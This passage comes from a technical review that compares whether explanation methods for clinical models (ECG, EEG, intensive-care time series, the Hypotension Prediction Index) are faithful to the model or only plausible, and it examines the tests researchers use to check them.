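Gumpfer and colleagues measured plausibility and did not test faithfulness. They avoided ablation because altering part of a heartbeat produces an unnatural signal, and the model's output may change because of the distortion as well as the missing evidence. Their results therefore do not show that the network relied on the ST segment. It may have used the T wave, which can also change in ischemia and lies outside the mask. If so, the sign-adjusted map would be more plausible than the LRP-ε map without being more faithful.

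They argue that comparing the methods is still informative. LRP-ε and its sign-adjusted variant explained the same network on the same recordings, so differences in what the network had learned cannot account for the gap between 4.6% and 63.8%. This is a strong point, although both figures could be correct if the two methods measure different things, as with the two versions of SHAP.

The researchers devised the sign adjustment themselves, which they disclose, and they have published their code. Their ranking of the methods held up when they moved the edges of the masks by up to 10 of the heartbeat's 500 time steps. When they widened the masks by 20 steps, several methods that follow signal height rose above chance, because the wider masks included part of the QRS complex. The masks also apply to every lead, so a map gets credit for highlighting the ST segment in a lead where a cardiologist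 would not look for ischemia. All four networks share one design and one dataset, and none of the conditions is a rhythm disorder, which a cardiologist diagnoses by comparing successive beats.

### Sleep stages

Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, found that Integrated Gradients matched the clinical reference best, though it had been among the weaker methods for ischemia. They trained a network to recognise sleep stages from one EEG channel near the front of the head. On recordings from 20 healthy adults, its labels matched the human scorers' on 87% of the 30-second segments. For each segment, they calculated how strong the stage's characteristic rhythm was at every moment, then correlated this with the relevance each explanation method assigned to that moment.

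| Stage | Rhythm | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | DeepLIFT | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Alpha, 8–13 Hz | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| N1 (drowsy) | Theta, 4–7 Hz | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| N2 (light sleep) | Spindles, 12–15 Hz | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| N3 (deep sleep) | Delta, 0.5–4 Hz | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| REM (dreaming) | Sawtooth waves, 2–6 Hz | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

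DeepLIFT, like Integrated Gradients, scores each input by comparing it with a baseline. Integrated Gradients came first in every stage, but its best correlation was a weak 0.29, so the strength of the delta waves accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the relevance ranks.

Much of this correlation may come from signal height. The reference is the size of a wave, and Integrated Gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT all multiply the gradient by the signal, so the reference and the explanation scores both tend to rise when the trace is large. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge this. The pattern across sleep stages also suggests it. Delta waves are the largest waves in sleep, and Integrated Gradients had its biggest lead over the plain gradient, which does not multiply by the signal, in deep sleep (0.29 against 0.01). For spindles, which are much smaller, the values were 0.20 and 0.13. The ECG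 study scored the raw trace as if it were an explanation, and doing the same here would show how much of the 0.29 comes from height alone. The researchers plan to add such a comparison.

The paper repeats the analysis on 100 patients grouped by the severity of their sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. For deep sleep, the correlation for Integrated Gradients was 0.31 in patients without apnea, 0.20 in mild cases, 0.27 in moderate cases and 0.22 in severe cases. These figures do not fall steadily with severity, although the paper describes a systematic decline, and the model recognised deep sleep poorly in all four groups. The paper's illustrations show the best-matching segments, so they make the match look better than it typically is. The waking example from patients without apnea has a correlation of 0.39, compared with an average of 0.09 for that group.

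A low correlation may also mean that time is the wrong scale for the explanation. A rhythm extends over many cycles, so no single moment contains it. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, designed a tiny network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It used two filters to tell waves of around 1 Hz from waves of around 4 Hz. When they applied Integrated Gradients to the points in time, it highlighted moments at regular intervals for both kinds of wave, which reveals little about the network's rule. When they applied it to the signal's frequencies, it highlighted the 1 Hz component for one kind and the 4 Hz component for the other. A sleep technician would probably find "mostly delta waves" more useful than a few highlighted seconds.

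### Which electrodes?

In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) checked explanations against both the model's behaviour and clinical knowledge. They applied six attribution methods to five EEG models, each pre-trained on large collections of recordings. For each combination of model and method, they ranked the channels by average attribution score. They then masked one channel at a time, replacing it with its average value, and ranked the channels again by how far the model's output fell. A high correlation between the two rankings means that the channels with the highest attribution scores tend to be the ones whose masking lowers the output most.

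One dataset contains 19-channel recordings from 34 people with major depression and 30 healthy people. For the CBraMod model, channel scores from Integrated Gradients correlated with the effects of masking at 0.98 for healthy people and 0.97 for people with depression. The top five channels for healthy people included all three that Ma and Wang count as clinically relevant, which are at the back of the head. Five random channels would include all three only about 1% of the time. For people with depression, the top five included three of the six frontal channels that Ma and Wang count as relevant. Five random channels would include at least three of those six about 15% of the time, so this match is much less convincing.

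Ma and Wang also divided the relevance among frequency bands. For healthy people, the alpha band scored highly at the back of the head, as expected. Gamma, the fastest band, also scored fairly highly across the scalp. They point out that gamma recordings often pick up muscle activity and tiny eye movements, so the model may be using signals that do not come from the brain.

The other main dataset, from Temple University Hospital, contains normal and abnormal clinical EEGs. On this dataset, plausibility and the masking check sometimes gave conflicting results. Each channel in the table below is the difference between two electrodes. Ma and Wang treat the channels at the back of the head as relevant for normal recordings.

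| Model and method, normal recordings | Correlation with masking | Top five channels with a relevant electrode |
|---|---|---|
| CBraMod, Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 3 |
| EEGMamba, LIME | 0.98 | 1 |
| BIOT, Integrated Gradients | −0.35 | 3 |

A neurologist would probably prefer BIOT's explanation to EEGMamba's, but masking suggests that only EEGMamba's describes its model well. EEGMamba's explanation includes two channels at the very front of the head, where electrodes also pick up blinks, so its odd appearance may be a useful warning about the model.

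The evidence for these rankings is thin. The results caption lists only one subject for normal recordings and one for abnormal ones, so the table may describe how the models treat a single person's EEG in each category. The masking check is also uncertain. Occlusion, one of the six methods, works by masking parts of the input, yet for BIOT its scores correlated at −0.41 with the effects of masking whole channels. Neighbouring electrodes also record overlapping signals, and correlated inputs can lead an explanation to assign importance to the wrong ones.

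Explanations of when something important happened were less reliable than explanations of where. Ma and Wang masked stretches of time in recordings of epileptic discharges and compared the effects with the relevance that the explanations assigned to each stretch. For CBraMod, the correlation was 0.8 for Integrated Gradients and −0.7 for occlusion, but the model divides each recording into only five stretches, too few for either result to be significant. EEGPT provides a better test because it uses 15 stretches, and its correlation was 0.06 for Integrated Gradients and 0.69 for occlusion.

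EEG-Xplain's final step gives the scores to a large language model, which writes a report for clinicians and uses its medical knowledge to assess whether the pattern is physiologically plausible. Given BIOT's channels for the normal recordings, the language model could write a sensible paragraph about the alpha rhythm at the back of the head. That paragraph would be correct about healthy brains, but the masking results give no reason to think it would accurately describe BIOT.

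## How can an explanation highlight a signal the model hardly uses?

Integrated Gradients gave its highest scores for BIOT to EEG channels that tended to matter less when Ma and Wang masked them. Such a mismatch can arise because many methods favour the tallest parts of a trace, as the ECG studies found. Other possible causes are correlation between channels, the baseline, the colour scale of the display, and the values that software substitutes for missing inputs.

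### Two correlated channels

Suppose a bedside model receives a patient's heart rate, *x*<sub>1</sub>, and breathing rate, *x*<sub>2</sub>, and its output is simply the heart rate:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$$

We measure both channels in standard deviations from the average patient. Both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. For a patient whose heart rate and breathing rate are both 2 standard deviations above average, the model's output is 2. The average output is 0, so SHAP divides 2 points between the channels.

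The Shapley formula uses the expected output for every set of known inputs. Here, the conditional and interventional versions of SHAP give different values only when the breathing rate alone is known. Many papers call the interventional version "marginal", as this report does from here on. The conditional version uses the average heart rate of patients who breathe this fast, which for Gaussian channels is the correlation times the breathing rate, or 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The marginal version uses the average heart rate of all patients, which is 0.

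| Inputs known | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Heart rate only | 2 | 2 |
| Breathing rate only | 1.6 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Averaging each channel's contribution over the two possible orders gives the conditional scores:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-1.6)=1.2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.6-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=0.8$$

and the marginal scores:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-0)=2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=0$$

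As in the lactate example, the conditional version assigns credit to an input the model never uses, in this case 40% of the total. More data would not change this, because these are exact values, not estimates.

The model doesn't use breathing rate, but breathing rate can still get the higher score. The conditional scores are *x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.4*x*<sub>2</sub> for heart rate and 0.4*x*<sub>2</sub> for breathing rate, so a patient with a heart rate of 1 and a breathing rate of 2 gets 0.2 for heart rate and 0.8 for breathing rate. Breathing rate scores higher whenever the heart rate is below 0.8*x*<sub>2</sub>. That is the average heart rate of patients whose breathing rate is *x*<sub>2</sub>, so this happens for half of all patients who breathe faster than average.

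*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses the same model to illustrate the problem, and credits the argument to 2020 papers by Janzing and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) adds that assigning importance to a variable that is not in the model breaks one of the axioms proposed for feature attributions.

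### Conditional or marginal?

Researchers still disagree about which version to use. The marginal version always gives an unused input a score of zero, which helps a developer check whether the model relies on a shortcut. It is also much easier to calculate, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), because the conditional version requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together.

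Defenders of the conditional version care about the information an input carries. Someone who knows only that a patient is breathing fast should expect a higher output from the heart-rate model, and the score of 0.8 reflects this. Conditional values show dependence on "the information communicated by each feature", a phrase *A Theoretical Framework* quotes from Jethani and colleagues. Shared credit can also reveal connections between variables that a developer had overlooked.

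Conditional scores can also be more stable when a hospital retrains its model. Suppose the two channels have a correlation of 0.98, the original model uses only the first, and the retrained model uses only the second. The two models would give nearly the same output for almost every patient. For a patient with a value of 2 on both channels, the marginal scores change from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2, while the conditional scores change only from 1.02 and 0.98 to 0.98 and 1.02. A doctor who cares only about the patient may reasonably prefer the conditional scores, but they would mislead a developer who needs to know what will happen if the second sensor fails.

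*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal version for explaining the model ("true to the model") and the conditional version for exploring relationships in the data ("true to the data"). A third option uses knowledge of which variables cause which, but that knowledge is often unavailable. The marginal version seems better for finding out what a clinical model uses, though it also has a weakness.

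### Replacement values that no real patient has

The marginal version can combine values from different patients, such as one patient's systolic pressure with another's diastolic. Some of these combinations are physically impossible, such as a diastolic pressure above the systolic. The model may not have been trained on anything like them, so its output for them can be almost arbitrary.

In the two-channel example, half of the substitute breathing rates for a patient with a heart rate of 2 are below average. Among real patients with that heart rate, only about 0.4% breathe more slowly than average. The substitution is harmless as long as the model ignores breathing rate, but suppose the model adds 3 to its output whenever the heart rate exceeds the breathing rate by more than 2. This happens in fewer than one in a thousand real patients, so nobody noticed it during testing.

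For a patient with a value of 2 on both channels, the quirk has no effect and the output is 2. But when the software keeps the heart rate and draws a breathing rate at random, the random value triggers the quirk half the time, and the average output rises to 3.5. Breathing rate's marginal score is then about ½ × (2 − 3.5) = −0.75, and heart rate's is about 2.75. A doctor would read these scores as evidence that the patient's breathing had lowered the risk substantially, although breathing rate makes no difference to the output for more than 999 in 1,000 patients.

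### What the patient is compared with

A fixed baseline can also make a minor input look important. Suppose a model's risk score is 2 × lactate + 0.1 × sodium, with both measured in mmol/L. Sodium matters little, because a change across its normal range, from about 135 to 145, adds only 1 point to the score, while a rise in lactate from 1 to 10 adds 18. For a patient with a lactate of 4 and a sodium of 140, three baselines give very different explanations.

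| Baseline | Lactate's score | Sodium's score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 8 | 14 |
| Typical patient (lactate 1, sodium 140) | 6 | 0 |
| Same patient six hours ago (lactate 5, sodium 130) | −2 | 1 |

With a baseline of zero, sodium appears to be the main reason for the score. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can live with a sodium of zero, so the comparison doesn't help a doctor. A typical patient is a better baseline for explaining why this patient's risk is high. The intensive care staff in Toronto wanted to know what had changed, and for that it is better to compare the patient with their own values from six hours earlier.

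*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes the choice of a fixed baseline as problematic and favors conditional or marginal values, partly because they average over many patients. Averaging removes the need to pick one reference patient, but someone still has to choose which patients to average over. If the average lactate is 1 on the wards and 3 in intensive care, a lactate of 4 gets a marginal score of 6 points against ward patients and only 2 against intensive care patients.

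### Colour scales

To display a saliency map, software turns its scores into colours. Common plotting software stretches the colours between the lowest and highest scores in each map, unless the developer sets fixed limits. The strongest region is then always the brightest, however small its effect.

| Region | Patient A: effect on predicted risk | Patient B: effect on predicted risk | Brightness on both maps |
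|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung base | 30 points | 0.3 points | 100% |
| Right lung base | 12 points | 0.12 points | 40% |
| Heart border | 3 points | 0.03 points | 10% |

The two maps look identical. A radiologist would see a bright left lung base in both and could easily conclude that the model had found something important in patient B, even though the whole map accounts for less than half a percentage point of risk. The ranking is right in both cases, so even a perfectly faithful attribution method would not prevent the mistake. When maps are compared with outlines, the pointing game and any threshold set at half the maximum would also treat the two maps as equally good.

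Developers could use the same colour scale for every patient and print the size of the effect in percentage points next to the map. However, a fixed scale makes small differences hard to see. In a study of intensive care patients, the values from RETAIN, a neural network whose attention weights serve as its explanation, covered such a narrow range that it was difficult to tell important readings from unimportant ones. Stretching the colours would make those differences visible but would also make them look larger than they are.

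### Explanations that change within five minutes

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) examines methods for explaining models that use critical care data recorded over time. Long recordings are an extreme case of correlated inputs. A patient's heart rate at 10:00 is usually almost the same as at 10:05, so a model could use either reading and make nearly the same prediction.

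Yadav and Subbian trained a model on 23,643 intensive care stays to predict circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. They defined circulatory failure as lactate above 2 mmol/L plus either low blood pressure or use of a drug that supports the circulation. The model receives 231 variables every five minutes for up to seven days, or up to 465,696 values per patient. It was accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.97. They applied 14 explanation methods to the records of two patients.

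Nine of the methods produce a separate map of all 465,696 values for each of the 2,016 predictions made during a stay. Nobody could read that many maps, and there is no agreed way of combining them. Yadav and Subbian compared maps for predictions five minutes apart and found that they differed sharply, although a patient's condition would rarely change much in that time. The gradient-based and SHAP methods also assigned most of the importance to the current reading and almost none to the preceding hours, so a doctor looking for the first signs of trouble would learn very little from their maps.

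A sudden change in a map does not prove that the map is wrong. A new lactate result might arrive between the two predictions, or the model itself might be erratic, and a faithful explanation of an erratic model should be erratic too. The paper does not report how much the predicted risk changed between the two readings. It also describes both patients as already in circulatory failure at the chosen moments, although the task was to predict failure in patients who did not yet have it. The model may therefore have been used outside the conditions it was trained for.

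An explanation is more clearly wrong when it credits readings taken after the prediction. Yadav and Subbian built the model so that a prediction could use only current and earlier readings, but the maps from occlusion, ablation and permutation (which shuffles values instead of removing them) still gave some credit to later ones. A clinician might see a fall in blood pressure at 10:30 highlighted as a reason for an alarm at 10:00.

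If the model cannot use later readings, removing one should not change the earlier prediction, and the score should be zero. The non-zero scores suggest that some later readings affected earlier predictions, or that the software was measuring something other than the change in the prediction. The first is possible because this kind of model groups consecutive readings into segments, and blocking information between segments would not stop a later reading from influencing an earlier one in the same segment. The paper does not investigate the cause, so these results are not good evidence against ablation itself.

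Yadav and Subbian prefer DynaMask and ExtremalMask, two methods that learn which parts of the recording to hide. The methods' maps changed gradually and became stronger as circulatory failure approached. Smooth maps like these are easier to read, but they may be no more faithful to the model. DynaMask is designed to favour smooth maps, so it could produce one even if the signals the model relied on changed abruptly.

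The sample is also only two patients. Yadav and Subbian chose them for their complete seven-day records and more than one period of circulatory failure, and judged the maps by eye. For several methods, the paper shows only one of the two patients. A sample this small can show that the problems occur, but not how often. They present their work as a guide for people developing and debugging models, and did not test any of the explanations with clinicians.

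### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index, a device already used in hospitals, raises similar questions. Developed by Edwards Lifesciences and now sold by BD, it warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall too low. It analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave and shows a number from 0 to 100, updated every 20 seconds. A higher number means a greater chance of hypotension. The studies below define hypotension as a mean arterial pressure (the average over the heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

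The index uses logistic regression on 23 features of the wave, which its developers selected from 3,022 individual features and about 2.6 million combinations. In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) argued that the index may have learned little beyond the pressure already on the monitor, although the feature selection suggests it detects something subtler.

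Their argument concerns how the developers chose the training examples. The positive examples came from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of hypotension, whatever the pressure was at that moment. The negative examples came from the middle of 30-minute periods in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. Every example with a pressure below 75 was therefore positive. A patient who had a pressure of 70 and recovered to 80 without treatment could not appear in the data.

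A model trained on these examples can predict hypotension perfectly whenever the pressure is below 75, and any other feature can only make that prediction worse. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore suspected that the index was almost directly converting the current pressure to another scale. In their simulation, choosing examples this way raised the area under the curve for pressure alone from 0.75 to 0.93, according to an accompanying editorial, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care* (Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London, 2022). Wijeysundera and colleagues found the argument persuasive but noted that the simulation did not include the index itself, which is proprietary. In a later position paper, *CON*, Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) still said only that the bias "may have" made the index learn almost exclusively from pressure.

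If they are right, an ordinary pressure alarm should do about as well as the index. In *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues tested this in 100 patients having surgery. The index's standard alarm, set at 85, agreed 97% of the time with an alarm that sounds when mean arterial pressure falls below 73 mmHg. A pressure threshold of 72 mmHg came closest to the index in predictive performance. About 32% of the index's alarms were correct, compared with 33% for the pressure alarm. For predicting hypotension within five minutes, the areas under the curve were 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for pressure.

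The 97% agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both alarms are silent most of the time. Two unrelated alarms that each sounded 15% of the time would still agree about 75% of the time. The similar accuracy is stronger evidence that a pressure alarm could replace the index.

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) replied to the critique in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* and found much the same. Five of the 14 authors worked for the company, Edwards Lifesciences, and several others had received fees from it. The team reanalysed data from 2,022 patients by starting from each reading and looking ahead for hypotension, which avoids the selection problem. They concluded that the index predicts hypotension accurately, with an area under the curve of 0.923 five minutes ahead. Current pressure scored 0.932,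 and was also slightly more accurate at 10 and 15 minutes.

Davies and colleagues object that any slowly changing measurement predicts itself well. Current heart rate, for example, predicted whether heart rate would be below 60 beats per minute ten minutes later with an area under the curve of 0.973. This is true, but pressure is still just as useful a predictor. They also warn against treating everyone whose pressure reaches 72 mmHg, because only 18% of such readings were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. False alarms are a concern, but Mulder and colleagues found about as many with the index.

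Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) found in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* that the index did give fewer false alarms than mean arterial pressure, but mainly because of a waiting rule. The monitor sounds an alarm as soon as the index reaches 85, but shows a pop-up window only if the index stays there for 40 seconds. They compared both kinds of alert with pressure alarms in 91 patients, then applied the same 40-second rule to pressure.

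| Alert | Alerts followed by hypotension |
|---|---|
| Index reaches 85 | 30.6% |
| Index stays at 85 or above for 40 seconds (pop-up) | 55.6% |
| Pressure falls below 72 mmHg | 27.3% |
| Pressure stays below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds | 50.2% |

The waiting rule accounts for about four-fifths of the pop-up's advantage over the simple pressure alarm. With the same rule, the two also warned equally early. Current monitors do not offer a 40-second pressure alarm, so the pop-up may still be the better choice for now, but this is little evidence of what the 23 features contribute.

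Based on an earlier study, BD's *Clinical Evidence Bibliography* for the product credits the index with "superior predictive ability" over commonly measured variables, but it also summarises Mulder and colleagues' results as "interchangeable performance" with pressure.

### What the monitor shows after an alarm

The pop-up prompts the anaesthetist to open a second screen, which groups measurements under three headings. Preload is how much the heart fills before each beat, contractility is how strongly it pumps, and afterload is the resistance it pumps against. The screen uses the variation in stroke volume (the blood pumped per beat) for preload, the steepest rise of the pressure wave for contractility, and a ratio called dynamic arterial elastance for afterload.

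The company presents these measurements as a guide to what is wrong with the patient. Edwards Lifesciences' European brochure, *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, says they help users "investigate and identify the root causes" of developing hypotension. Its American counterpart, *Acumen intelligent decision support suite* (2023), describes a newer display that highlights "potential targets for intervention". A briefing from NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England, also describes the screen as a way to look for the potential root cause (*Acumen IQ sensor for predicting hypotension risk*, 2023). BD's *Acumen HPI Software* page makes a similar claim.

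The screen shows measurements, not feature attributions, so it does not show how much each of the 23 features contributed to the index. None of these documents describes the measurements as the reasons the index rose. But an anaesthetist who follows an alarm to the screen and finds one abnormal value could easily take that value for the reason.

Suppose a patient's pressure drifts down to 71 mmHg and the alarm sounds. The second screen shows a high variation in stroke volume, which can mean that the patient would respond to fluid. Giving fluid may be the right decision, but if the index rose only because the pressure fell, the alarm adds no evidence that the patient needs fluid instead of a drug that tightens the blood vessels. An anaesthetist who thinks the index detected a lack of fluid would be counting the variation in stroke volume twice.

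The regulatory documents are more cautious than the brochures. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index Feature Software* says this type of device supplements other vital signs and is "not intended to independently direct therapy". A later clearance summary on Innolitics says clinicians should not base treatment decisions solely on the index. These warnings cover how clinicians should use the number, but not what produced it.

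### Do matching alarms show what the index uses?

Davies and colleagues deny that the index just reflects pressure. They say that the model doesn't use mean, systolic or diastolic pressure directly as features, that all 23 features are mathematical combinations, and that none dominates because their median influences are similar. They also report that the index ranged from 7 to 98 when the pressure was 75 mmHg.

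A model can depend on blood pressure without having it as a direct feature. Mean arterial pressure is roughly the heart's output multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels, so a feature that multiplied estimates of the two would largely reproduce it. A model can also depend on pressure without having a dominant feature. Suppose it has 23 features, and pressure and independent noise each account for half of every feature's variance. Each feature would have a correlation of only 0.71 with pressure, and all would have the same influence, but their sum would have a correlation of 0.98 with pressure because the noise mostly cancels out. A feature attribution for this model would list 23 modest contributions without showing that they all carried the same signal.

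The range from 7 to 98 is better evidence for the company, because an index calculated from pressure alone would give one value at a given pressure. However, these are the extremes from more than 4 million readings, and 75 mmHg is at the edge of the range the critique addressed, so values at 70 mmHg would be more informative. Rellum and colleagues also found a range of pressures at the same index value, which suggests that the shape of the wave has some influence on the index.

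Estimates vary on how closely the index is related to pressure. Davies and colleagues found that pressure accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. They describe the relationship as non-linear, so this figure would understate it if they fitted a straight line. For intensive care patients on kidney support, *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* reports a comparable figure of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The patients and calculations differ, so neither figure establishes how much the rest of the wave matters.

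Even a perfect match between the alarms would not show how the index weighs its inputs. In the earlier example, a model that used only heart rate and one that used only a channel with a correlation of 0.98 would sound almost the same alarms. The index could likewise rely on features of the wave that usually change along with pressure. Mulder and colleagues' results are good evidence that hospitals could replace the index's alarm with a simpler one, but much weaker evidence about how the index uses its inputs. To test whether it relies on these other features, someone with access to the algorithm could create waves that change shape while the mean pressure stays the same, and see whether the index moves.

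## How can one test whether a model uses what the explanation highlights?

In most tests of faithfulness, including the one suggested for the Hypotension Prediction Index, researchers change part of the input and check whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. In some tests, they change the model or its training data instead. All of these tests can mislead, often because the change does more than remove the evidence.

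### Deletion and insertion curves

To produce a deletion curve, researchers blank out regions of the input one at a time, starting with the region the explanation ranks highest, and record the prediction after each step. If the model relies most on the highest-ranked regions, the prediction should fall early. For an insertion curve, they start from a blank input and restore the regions in the same order, so the prediction should rise early.

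Suppose a model predicts a 90% risk of pneumonia from an X-ray, and 10% when all four regions of the image are blanked out. The left lung base adds 50 percentage points and the other three regions add 10 each. Map A ranks the left lung base first, and map B ranks it third.

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 90% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.35 |
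| Map B | 90% | 80% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.55 |

The area is the average height of the curve, so a smaller area is better for deletion. A larger area is better for insertion, where map A gets 0.65 and map B gets 0.45. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give map A 0.30 and map B −0.10.

Researchers who work with text or patient records often use two related scores:

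$$\mathrm{Comp}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\bigl[p(x)-p(x_{\setminus k})\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Suff}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\bigl[p(x)-p(x_{k})\bigr]$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the original prediction, *p*(*x*<sub>∖k</sub>) is the prediction without the top *k* features, and *p*(*x*<sub>k</sub>) is the prediction with only those features. *K* is the set of cut-offs researchers average over. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its top features lowers the prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only them preserves it. With *k* = 1, map A has a comprehensiveness of 50 points and a sufficiency of 30, while map B has 10 and 70.

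The scores depend on how words are removed. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested language models that classify a text in one step without writing an answer. On a general reasoning task, SHAP rankings for the smallest model had a comprehensiveness of 0.66 when Delaunay deleted the words and 0.58 when he replaced them with a placeholder. Random rankings scored 0.20 with deletion and 0.30 with placeholders. The gap between SHAP and random rankings probably narrowed because the model reacted to the placeholders as well as to the missing words. Gumpfer and colleagues avoided ablation in their ECG study for a similar reason.

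Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, object that deletion and insertion curves assume a map's ranking is meaningful while evaluating it. This seems too harsh, because map B's poor ranking does lower its score. However, the curves only compare rankings and do not show whether the model depends on a particular structure, such as the left ventricle, which a cardiologist would want to know.

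### Removing features and retraining

Researchers can avoid testing a model on records with gaps it wasn't trained on by training a new model. They remove the features that the explanation ranks highest from every record, train the new model on what is left and measure how much accuracy drops. If it drops much more than after removing random features, the top-ranked features contain information that the task needs. Han and Kim trace this procedure to a 2019 benchmark by Hooker and colleagues.

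Retraining a model without the features an explanation highlights tests a new model, not the one whose explanation the doctor sees. Suppose a sepsis model uses the heart rate from the ECG and ignores the nearly identical pulse rate from a finger clip. A faithful explanation ranks heart rate first. When researchers remove heart rate and retrain, the new model learns to use pulse rate and does just as well, so the faithful explanation looks wrong.

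The blanked-out areas can also carry information. If a pneumothorax map always covers the chest drain, blanking out the highlighted area leaves a drain-shaped hole, and a model retrained on these images can learn to diagnose from the hole. Retraining therefore seems more useful for finding out which measurements a hospital could do without than for checking an explanation of an existing model.

### Randomising the weights

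Another test keeps the input the same and replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. This removes what the network learned about disease, so its saliency map should look very different from the original. If the two maps look alike, the map mostly reflects the image or the layout of the network. *READ* describes a version that randomises all the weights at once. It also describes a check of whether the map depends on the class it is meant to explain, since a radiologist learns very little about pneumonia or a broken rib if the maps for both look the same.

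Comparing explanations from a trained network with those from a scrambled one could catch some problems with ECG explanations. Several methods multiply the gradient by the height of the signal, and scrambling the network doesn't change the height of the R peak. A map from an untrained network might therefore highlight the R peaks and look sensible.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still rank the trained model's inputs in the wrong order of importance.

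### Planting a known signal

For most clinical models, nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Researchers can get around this by planting a signal themselves, which Delaunay did in two ways.

One dataset contained 300 computer-generated descriptions of emergency patients, which the models had to classify as immediate, urgent or non-urgent. Each description had two neutral sentences and one or two sentences with clinical signs that determined the right answer, such as a blood pressure of 68/40. A third of the descriptions also had a confounder, an alarming sentence with no diagnostic value, such as one about a very worried family. If the clinical signs took up 12 words, Delaunay looked at the 12 words that the explanation scored highest and counted how many came from each kind of sentence.

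| Method | Top words from clinical signs | Top words from the confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 55–56% | 12–16% |
| LIME | 50–52% | 13% |
| SHAP | 48–49% | 14–19% |
| Random ranking | 33–34% | 25–26% |

The ranges cover two questions put to the same small model, how urgent the case was and whether the patient needed immediate care. All three methods favoured the clinical signs and mostly avoided the confounders, but about half of their top words were not from the clinical signs.

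This is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. Delaunay controlled what made the patient urgent, but not what the model used. If mentions of worried relatives had swayed the model, a faithful explanation would have highlighted them and scored worse. In one description, a woman has been having a seizure for over five minutes and has very low blood pressure. SHAP gave its second-highest score to the word "emergency" in "emergency department". A doctor would call that score a mistake, but the model may have responded to the word.

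The figures also leave out descriptions that the model classified wrongly, and the model got the level of urgency right only 64% of the time. Delaunay explained this model's answers for only 100 texts, including some from the general reasoning task, so the confounder figures must come from a small number of patients.

The other approach gives firmer evidence. Delaunay told the models to classify a routine note as immediate if it contained an arbitrary code word, such as "velvet", and kept the tests in which the model did so. Removing the word cut the probability of "immediate" from about 98% to below 1%, so the model clearly depended on it. In all 22 tests with a single code word, all three methods ranked that word first. This is good evidence of faithfulness, but only in an easy case where one word had nearly all the influence.

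### Replacing the ventricle

Han and Kim used ablation to test whether models rely on the left ventricle, a structure clinicians already care about. The models estimate ejection fraction, the share of the ventricle's blood that leaves with each beat, from ultrasound videos of the heart. The adult dataset has 10,030 videos, and an expert had traced the ventricle in two frames of each, when it was fullest and when it was emptiest. One model was a convolutional network called R(2+1)D, and the other a transformer called VideoMAE.

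They first scored the saliency maps in the usual way, by dividing each frame into a 7-by-7 grid, keeping roughly the top 30% of each map and calculating how much of it fell inside the expert's tracing. On the adult videos, random maps scored 0.164. The transformer's maps scored 3.55 times chance and the convolutional network's 4.20 times, so a cardiologist would probably conclude that both models concentrated on the ventricle, the convolutional network slightly more.

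Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle. Blacking it out would have left a dark patch that the model might react to, so they filled it with pixels drawn from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of grid cells outside both the ventricle and the area that the map highlighted. The corrected effect is

$$u=|EF_{\mathrm{abl}}-EF_0|-|EF_{\mathrm{ctl}}-EF_0|$$

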